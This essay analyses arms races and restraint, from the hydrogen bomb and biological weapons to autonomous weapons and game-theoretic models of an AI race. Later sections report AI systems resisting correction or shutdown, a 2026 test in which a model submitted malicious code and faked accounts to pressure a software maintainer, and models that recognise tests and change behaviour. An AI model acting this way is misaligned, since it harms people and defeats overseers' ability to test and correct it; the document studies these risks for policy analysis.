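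The United States and the Soviet Union both pursued the hydrogen bomb, as rivals do in a security dilemma, but this does not establish that the Soviet Union would have stopped if the United States had. In July 1950 the Soviet weapons laboratory considered a large atomic bomb that its scientists thought fully competitive with the hydrogen bomb then being designed. The laboratory's council decided, out of ambition as much as fear, that the atomic bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, which would demonstrate mastery of a new source of practically unlimited energy.

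Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were the basis for the first Soviet hydrogen bombs and who later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, doubted that American restraint would have helped. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he said that Moscow would have seen any American decision to hold off, temporary or permanent, as either a clever feint or stupidity, and in both cases would "avoid the trap and immediately take advantage of the enemy's stupidity". According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he also dismissed the idea of an agreement of the kind that Fermi and Rabi had in mind. His opinion carries weight because he knew the programme from the inside, but in 1949 he was a 28-year-old physicist, and he was guessing how Stalin would have answered an offer that nobody made.

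### Was a test ban possible?

Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between his two options, but that his advisers should have given him a third, which was to propose that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union test a hydrogen bomb. Both countries could have continued research on paper, since neither could be sure a weapon worked without testing it. The equipment that had detected the Soviet atomic explosion in 1949 would have revealed a violation, so Stalin would not have had to admit inspectors. The offer had to come before the first successful test, because afterwards one side would already have the weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during World War II, urged a delay for this reason in 1952, but by then the programme had too much momentum.

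The proposal would have made it much less dangerous for a country to restrain itself while its rival cheated, which is the change Jervis considered most important. People have disagreed about how dangerous such restraint already was. Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy. But the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. As Bundy summarises York's reasoning, even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet test, they would have had plenty of time to catch up, and a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect them meanwhile.

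The test record supports York. *Sakharov's H-bomb* estimates that the Soviet Union was three years behind the United States in corresponding designs. The often-cited gap of about ten months is based on a Soviet test in August 1953, but the paper describes the device tested as a big boosted atomic bomb. Truman therefore probably overestimated L, the loss a state avoids by adopting when its rival adopts. With a smaller L, even a modest chance of Soviet agreement would have justified making an offer.

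York's calculation leaves out domestic politics, which made falling behind far more dangerous for Truman than for the country. Bundy doubted that any president could have survived the reaction if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then announced a breakthrough.

A test ban would also have had to specify how much fusion a bomb could use. Oppenheimer's committee wanted to keep boosted bombs, which involve some fusion, and the Soviet device of 1953 used a good deal of it. Negotiators would have had to agree on a limit at a time when neither government would discuss its designs. The ban might still have been worth proposing.

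Bundy complained that neither government ever raised the question with the other, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. He blamed several things, including the deep distrust of the period and the bitterness between the bomb's supporters and opponents. Secrecy also narrowed the discussion. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, never learned how many atomic bombs his own country had, so he could not judge whether it needed a bigger one.

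There is good evidence that Oppenheimer's committee preferred a world without the hydrogen bomb, but much weaker evidence that the American and Soviet governments did. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be second to none, and Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation. The hydrogen bomb is therefore a less clear case of two countries building what neither wanted than is often assumed. The case does show that fear can prevent leaders from finding out whether a bargain exists.

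### Why the United States could give up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as anthrax bacteria to cause disease. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A few months later Nixon also renounced toxin weapons, which use the poisons that organisms produce. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do anything in return.

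Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. The American armed forces saw some military use in them. Their large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over a wide area. But germs act slowly and their spread depends on the weather, so a commander could not count on them to stop an attack. The United States could also respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that by perfecting germ weapons the United States would show poorer countries how to acquire a means of mass killing that they could afford.

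The United States expected to be no worse off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept them (in the games, L was zero or less), so it could give them up without trusting Moscow.

Oppenheimer's committee had also argued that existing weapons made a new one unnecessary, but it was overruled. In 1949 the United States had just lost its nuclear monopoly, and the hydrogen bomb promised more of the destructive power on which its strategy relied. By 1969 both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons could add little to them. People objected to both weapons on moral grounds. Those objections failed in 1949, when the Joint Chiefs favoured the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 the military assessment also favoured giving up the weapon, and so did the public, which was already angry about chemical weapons after a nerve-gas trial in Utah apparently killed thousands of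 sheep. Moral objections seem to have had the most influence when the weapon was least useful, although two decisions by one country are too few to establish a pattern.

Britain, which had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, proposed a treaty on germ weapons separate from the slower talks on chemical ones. This became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but permits work on vaccines and other protection. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already decided to give up the weapons.

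The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts. Around the time it joined, it greatly expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people to prepare anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

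The Soviet cheating is evidence against the Oppenheimer majority's hope that a good example would restrain Moscow, and it is what Sakharov's account would predict. But it does not show whether Soviet leaders acted from greed or fear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991 and found no programme. The retired American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret germ-weapons work through double agents. If he is right, American intelligence made Moscow less confident that the United States had given up germ weapons, as it in fact had.

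The United States did not go back to making germ weapons when it learned that the Soviet Union had secretly kept its program. It spent more on defence against them and relied on its other forces to deter an attack. The Soviet cheating had done little harm to its military position, as Nixon had expected. The danger to everyone else was more serious, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk showed. A state can give up a weapon it does not need without much military risk, even if a rival cheats, but its restraint alone will not eliminate the weapon.

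### Autonomous weapons and faster decisions

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons are part of a wider military adoption of AI. Armed forces from Ukraine to Gaza were already using AI to process information and identify targets, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025).

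In the Brookings exchange to which Xiao contributed, the American analyst Melanie Sisson described how an AI malfunction could become a crisis. A system might fail because of an error that nobody can identify, or because interference distorts the signals it receives. The country that suffers the damage would see only a hostile act, and if it responded with its own AI systems, those might fail too. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, warned of an "intelligentized arms race" and said that human control of such systems is often a formality. An article in China-US Focus also describes military AI as both an area of competition and a source of shared danger, including loss of control.

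Both countries are building the weapons anyway. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, presented it as a way to overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had received hundreds of drones, according to press reports. That month the US Air Force flew the first prototype of an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to accompany piloted fighters, and a competing prototype followed in October. In January 2026 the Pentagon told the armed forces, in a new AI strategy, to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

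In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority, and predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. A parade reveals little about how much such machines can do without human control, so American planners have to guess. Like Truman, they have an incentive to ask what their rival can do.

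Fear is only part of the explanation, because autonomy also has practical advantages whatever the rival does. Russian and Ukrainian forces constantly jam each other's radio links, which makes a drone that needs a pilot useless, while one that can find the target on its own may still succeed. States that gave up biological weapons did so because they lost nothing by stopping, and that reason is hard to apply to a technology this useful in war.

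Smaller wars add to the pressure by demonstrating what works. Armed forces today can watch other countries' drones in action, whereas in 1949 Oppenheimer's committee could not know whether a hydrogen bomb would work until someone tested it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that such wars will probably accelerate military AI competition, since they test new capabilities and spread them to other countries. They also point out that the superpowers kept Cold War proxy conflicts from turning into direct war partly because leaders had hours to decide. AI could shorten that time. They do not estimate the size of these effects, and they think AI may also improve crisis management.

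It is also uncertain whether the two governments would prefer joint restraint. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined them so narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, that the ban would cover hardly any weapons an army would want. The United States has opposed a ban and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. For most autonomous weapons, the situation may be closer to deadlock than to a stag hunt. The two governments have more reason to hold back where a mistake would be catastrophic for both, and they have already agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

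In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon responded by treating the company as a supply-chain risk. When a firm refuses to take part, a government that believes it is in a race will look for another firm.

### How a dangerous technology becomes hard to give up

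The United States and Russia kept their hydrogen bombs after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Fear of a rival may explain why states adopt a weapon, but not why they keep it for so long. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, addresses this second question. He draws on earlier work by Nathan Sears about why governments fail to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

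Timing partly explains whether rivals adopt or give up a harmful technology. When the atomic bomb was new, many leading scientists and some politicians wanted to put atomic energy under international control, or even to create a world government. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports several explanations for the failure, including secrecy, worries about sovereignty and a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. Rendall, in the online summary *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, emphasizes that leaders did not yet see an overriding threat. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

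Armed forces, alliances and strategies had formed around the weapons before most people recognised the danger. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new and its harms are still uncertain. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to remove.

Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons appear to benefit their owners now and leave much of the danger for later. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive when they happen. People alive now get most of that benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations and other countries. If the chance of nuclear war were, for example, half a percent a year, the risk would be about 2 percent over a president's four-year term, about 39 percent over a century and about 92 percent over five centuries. Each government can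 reasonably regard the danger during its own term as small and leave the problem to the next.

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, concluded that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. This follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but if it kept falling quickly enough, the cumulative risk could remain well below certainty. The argument about incentives holds either way, because a president facing a 2 percent risk and an election has little reason to take on the problem.

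Lock-in can turn a stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma into deadlock, because two states that both wanted to avoid a weapon may come to value it once they have it. Even Bundy, who regretted the missed test ban, conceded in 1982 that some features of hydrogen bombs could help a sober policy of deterrence. Reassurance could have prevented the hydrogen bomb in 1949, if Stalin was open to it, but it would achieve much less with governments that have come to depend on the weapon.

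Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI. Many writers treat advanced AI as a danger that people have to get through only once to be safe. In the summary, Rendall questions this because keeping AI systems in line with human intentions may be long and messy work, and a solution might not last. Each further step could then bring large gains at a small risk, but the risks would add up. The comparison is persuasive about incentives. It also understates the problem in one respect, because a nuclear arsenal sits unused on most days, while people use AI for ordinary work and would feel its loss at once.

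### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they can make the comparison useful, by showing which policies suited to nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

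The hydrogen bomb is a good candidate for a technology that rivals could have given up, through Bundy's test ban. The ban depended on the fact that nobody could rely on the bomb without a test explosion large enough for foreign instruments to detect. A developer can test an AI model in an ordinary data centre without any instrument abroad detecting it. Giving up capable AI models would also cost both countries a great deal, whereas giving up the hydrogen bomb would have cost neither economy anything because it had no civilian use.

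In these respects AI is more like biology. The same laboratory skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme inside what looked like a drug company. That is a discouraging precedent for any AI agreement that relies only on promises. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it did not need biological weapons. It would be much less willing to accept a treaty that let China develop powerful military AI in secret.

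Three cases are a small sample, and arms races attract more attention than weapons that nobody built. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. Many still need checking, and some may be technologies that did not work. But a list that long is a reason not to treat Dafoe's argument about competitive selection as a forecast for every invention.

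The history is a better guide to particular military uses of AI than to AI as a whole. Either government could refuse a use that its own officers considered unreliable if it had another way to meet the same threat, as the United States did with germ weapons. But American and Chinese companies want general-purpose models for reasons unrelated to the rivalry, so a government that restricted these models would face a large loss at home even if it were certain that the other side would do the same.

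## When the technology endangers its own builder

A state that races to build advanced AI could make itself less safe even if its rival did nothing, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, including the people who built it. This differs from the classic security dilemma, in which arming makes a state safer at least until its rival responds. A hydrogen bomb, for example, mainly threatened the country it was aimed at.

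The first atomic bomb is the nearest precedent. During World War II, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Calculations showed this to be very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues remained worried until the first test in 1945. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about how close Germany was to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". A single successful test ended Teller's worry, but a similar worry about AI could return with each more capable model.

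### Why a builder might lose control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward only approximates what they intend, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also acts on a system's behaviour and reveals little about the reasons for it, so two systems with different goals could behave identically during training and very differently afterwards. The alignment problem is the task of making AI systems act as people intend.

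An AI system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system would have a reason to resist correction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that this could produce a security dilemma between people and AI. People might fear that a system was about to gain power over them, and the system might predict that they would shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

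Competition comes into it because precautions take time. The models below all assume that a developer can go faster by being less careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

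A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by an amount called the lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − lead. The most it can expect from overtaking is therefore just under s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

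s − lead > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader can therefore be as careful as lead/e without being overtaken. It has no reason to be less careful than that, since it would win anyway and would only add to its own risk. Its safety level is

s = the smaller of 1 and lead/e

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the trailing team, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

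With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2. Both would do better, with 1 and 0.5, if the leader could take full precautions and still win. But the trailing team could then overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, because a trusting leader would lose. With this lead, the leader can safely take full precautions only if enmity falls to 0.2 or less.

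At e = 1, the trailing team gains nothing if the leader wins, even if the win is perfectly safe, so it has nothing to lose by speeding up. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials who feared falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology.

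The percentages, which are not forecasts, are high because each unit of safety takes away a unit of capability, so a lead of 0.2 leaves room for little safety. If most useful precautions barely slowed a team down, the same lead would allow much more. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about capabilities and differences in enmity between teams, and did not model how a race unfolds over time. The model also leaves out agreements, sabotage and war, and it assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is.

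Another simplification is that only the winner's safety matters, when the loser may also test and use dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous if the loser's safety matters too, because some of the benefit of each state's precautions goes to its rival. When both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows how capable it is, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted. The assumption that both states' safety matters fits the United States and China better, since both already have powerful models in use.

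### When it helps to know how the rival is doing

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is often no safer when each side knows where the other stands. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: capability from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster: capability from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
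| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. If they also know each other's capability, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams.

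In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the outcome and used "decisiveness" to mean how much a small advantage matters in the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 5 and 88 percent if it is 10. If decisiveness is unlimited, their model gives the same lead/e formula.

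They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to be rewarded. Decisiveness also determines whether it is better for states to know each other's capabilities or only their own. Knowing each other's capabilities makes a race safer if the gap between them is large, but more dangerous if it is small. In an example with enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

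Two episodes from the late 1950s illustrate how accurate information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the alarm. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the Americans accurate evidence that they were slightly behind. They sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Both examples concern speed and spending more than safety, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

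A race can also become more decisive while it is under way. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission while a bomb still seemed remote, and the Americans began to conceal theirs around 1940, when success looked more likely. The AI race could become more decisive too. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and an announcement that a rival was only weeks behind would give the leader a reason to skip tests.

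These results are about knowing how capable a rival is. The models do not include promises to be careful, so the results are not evidence against inspections to check that a rival is keeping such promises, although inspectors may also learn how close the race is.

### When safer technology raises the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied a race in which states can wait. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Its knowledge grows over time, though it cannot be sure when the next advance will come. A disaster harms both states, and both consider it worse than losing the race.

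In this model, making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is a step ahead. If using the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, both states hold off. If they draw level before either has fully mastered the technology, they use only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Between those figures, the trailing state still waits. An advance that lowered the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 would do harm, because states would use a technology they had considered too dangerous. Once the risk is low enough that both states use the technology anyway, further safety improvements help.

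This creates a problem for anyone who develops a partial solution to alignment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share it, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Whether to share or wait depends on what the rival would do without the help. American and Chinese companies already release capable models without having solved the alignment problem, so sharing is more likely to make existing behaviour safer than to encourage new risks. The argument for waiting is stronger for a military system that both countries are still holding back because it is unreliable.

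The model's other surprising result is that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is far behind gives up, since cutting corners would not help it win. A state that is somewhat behind may have a chance of winning, but only if it uses its technology before the technology is ready. If it is hostile enough to its rival to care strongly about losing, it will take that risk, and the leader may take more risks in response. If the trailing state caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely.

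People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so their choices reflected more than a personal taste for risk. A government has advisers, rival departments and much more at stake than a participant in an experiment, but the result makes it more plausible that a country that falls behind would act recklessly.

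China is months behind the United States and has many capable developers, which makes it more like the dangerous laggard than the one that gives up. A policy that slightly widened the gap could therefore increase the danger. But the model does not show that the United States should help China catch up, because the result depends on how hostile the two sides are and how well the trailing state's technology works, and nobody has measured either for AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think that reducing hostility may be more effective than adjusting the gap.

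### Can a lead buy time for safety?

In the lead/e formula, a larger lead allows more safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument for racing in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the country could use part of its lead for extra alignment work when AI began to speed up its own development, then use its strong position to oversee the creation of an international safety regime.

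In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but set out two further reasons for it. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, because results from weaker models may not carry over. Capable models might also do much of the alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

A developer with no lead has little time for caution, but racing to get a lead can also increase enmity. In the model, if a crash programme raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would still be 0.4. If enmity rose to 0.9, its safety level would fall to about 0.33. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, whereas a real government might prefer to keep extending it. Even a government that chose safety may have little time, because a leader that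 is six months ahead loses its whole lead if it stops for six months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines the very safety research that is supposed to justify racing. They use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers must keep their systems' capabilities below the highest level they can handle safely. Much of today's safety research consists of tests that can show developers when they are about to cross that line, but such tests are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without losing ground to rivals.

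They also argue that if racing doubled the pace of AI development, each generation of models would be the most advanced for only half as long, so researchers would have half the time to study it or use it for safety work before a more dangerous one replaced it. A race might bring in enough money and staff to make up for the lost time. But competition gives companies a reason to put most of the extra resources into capability, so safety research would need a protected share.

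Some of the necessary work is political and hard to speed up. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate agreements, and secrecy makes public debate harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. A technical solution to alignment would prevent only the takeover, though it might help with the others.

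Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the United States won. The plan assumes that China would neither attack beforehand nor refuse the American terms afterwards. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence is aligned. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. Another government might behave differently from the Trump administration, but a lead makes people safer only if whoever holds it is willing to give up some of it.

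In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control would be greatest. The case for a lead as a safety margin is therefore strongest when progress is gradual and the leader is already ahead and can credibly promise to use its advantage for safety. The same case is a much weaker reason to start a race.

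### The evidence from 2026

How much this matters depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and experts disagree widely about that. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

Events in 2026 provided more direct evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI, AISI and the independent evaluation group METR as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. OpenAI and METR investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

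In July, during a test run by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI investigated and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the test does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

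Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which Rendall and colleagues cite, advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour because of it. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

People could still stop and investigate the systems in these incidents, so they were not a full loss of control. The incidents are good evidence that current training does not reliably make models follow rules, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable model would seek lasting power or gain it. One government could reasonably see them as faults that engineers will fix, and another as early signs of something worse.

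### How beliefs about the danger change the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a change of beliefs could turn the AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They begin with someone who favours racing and values racing alone at 4, joint restraint at 3, joint racing at 2 and restraining alone at 0. *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organisation RAND, is also about a prisoner's dilemma.

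Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of joint racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive lead. Even with these changes, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. The result changes only when they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and perhaps deterrence would make AI safer. Much of their case therefore depends on whether cooperation would make AI safer.

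They change the scores by judgement, but the chance of losing control can also be put into the game directly. Suppose that, as long as people keep control of AI, the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (5 for racing alone, 4 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone). Losing control is worth −20 to both states, whoever causes it. Each state that races adds the same chance of losing control, so the chance doubles if both race. The table shows the average result of each choice.

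| Chance added by each racing state | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race 4.5, restrain 4 | Race 1.1, restrain −0.4 | Always race |
| 6% | Race 3.5, restrain 4 | Race −0.6, restrain −1.2 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% | Race 2.5, restrain 4 | Race −2.4, restrain −2 | Always restrain |

With these numbers, racing is always better if the added chance of losing control is below 4 percent, and restraint is always better if it is above about 8 percent. In between, the game is a stag hunt. At 6 percent, a government should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than about 53 percent likely to do the same. These figures depend on how bad losing control would be. If its payoff were −200, a government would no longer gain by racing against a restrained rival once the added chance reached about half a percent.

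Two governments with different beliefs about the risk of disaster may both end up racing. Suppose one puts the chance at 2 percent and the other at 6. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer joint restraint, but it can see that the first will race, so it races too. If the second put the chance at 10 percent, it would hold back, but the first would still race and expose both to the danger. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, they similarly found that a state facing a less careful rival becomes less careful itself. Convincing the less worried government of the danger would therefore do more good than worrying the other one further.

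The table also assumes that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If one country's racing already created nearly all the danger, the other would add little by joining, and racing would still be the best response to a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection and take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

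The classic security dilemma describes the AI competition well as long as both governments think they are unlikely to lose control of the technology. If both came to believe that racing was likely to end in a loss of control, and that their own part in the race added to the danger, they would have a selfish reason to slow down even if they trusted each other no more than before. The evidence so far is too uncertain to convince a government that does not want to believe this.

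## Whether AI for defence can be told from AI for attack

Losing control of AI would endanger both the United States and China. The older fear, that a rival will use its new capabilities to attack, depends on whether those capabilities are useful for attack or only for defence. An army that can cross the border worries a country's neighbours even if the country has no plan to invade, whereas border forts alone give them little reason to worry.

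### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell measures meant for defence from those meant for attack. The offence-defence balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The two variables combine into four situations, which the table lists from most to least dangerous for states that only want to be safe.

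| Can others tell defence from attack? | Which has the advantage? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Attack | "Doubly dangerous" | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
| No | Defence | A milder security dilemma | Most periods of history |
| Yes | Attack | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines after submarines become easy to find (hypothetical) |
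| Yes | Defence | "Doubly stable" | Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons |

In the worst case, a state seeking security has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and has good reason to use them first. Before World War I, European leaders expected a short war in which whichever side moved first would gain a lead that the other could not make up. But trenches and machine guns stopped most attacks. Europe appears twice in the table because its leaders acted on the mistaken belief that their weapons favoured attack.

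An advantage for defence slows an arms race even when defensive and offensive weapons look alike. Suppose one dollar of defence offsets two dollars of attack. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival needs to spend only $50 million to be as safe as before. The first state then needs only $25 million to respond, and spending soon levels off. If offsetting one dollar of attack took two dollars of defence, each response would be twice as large as the one before.

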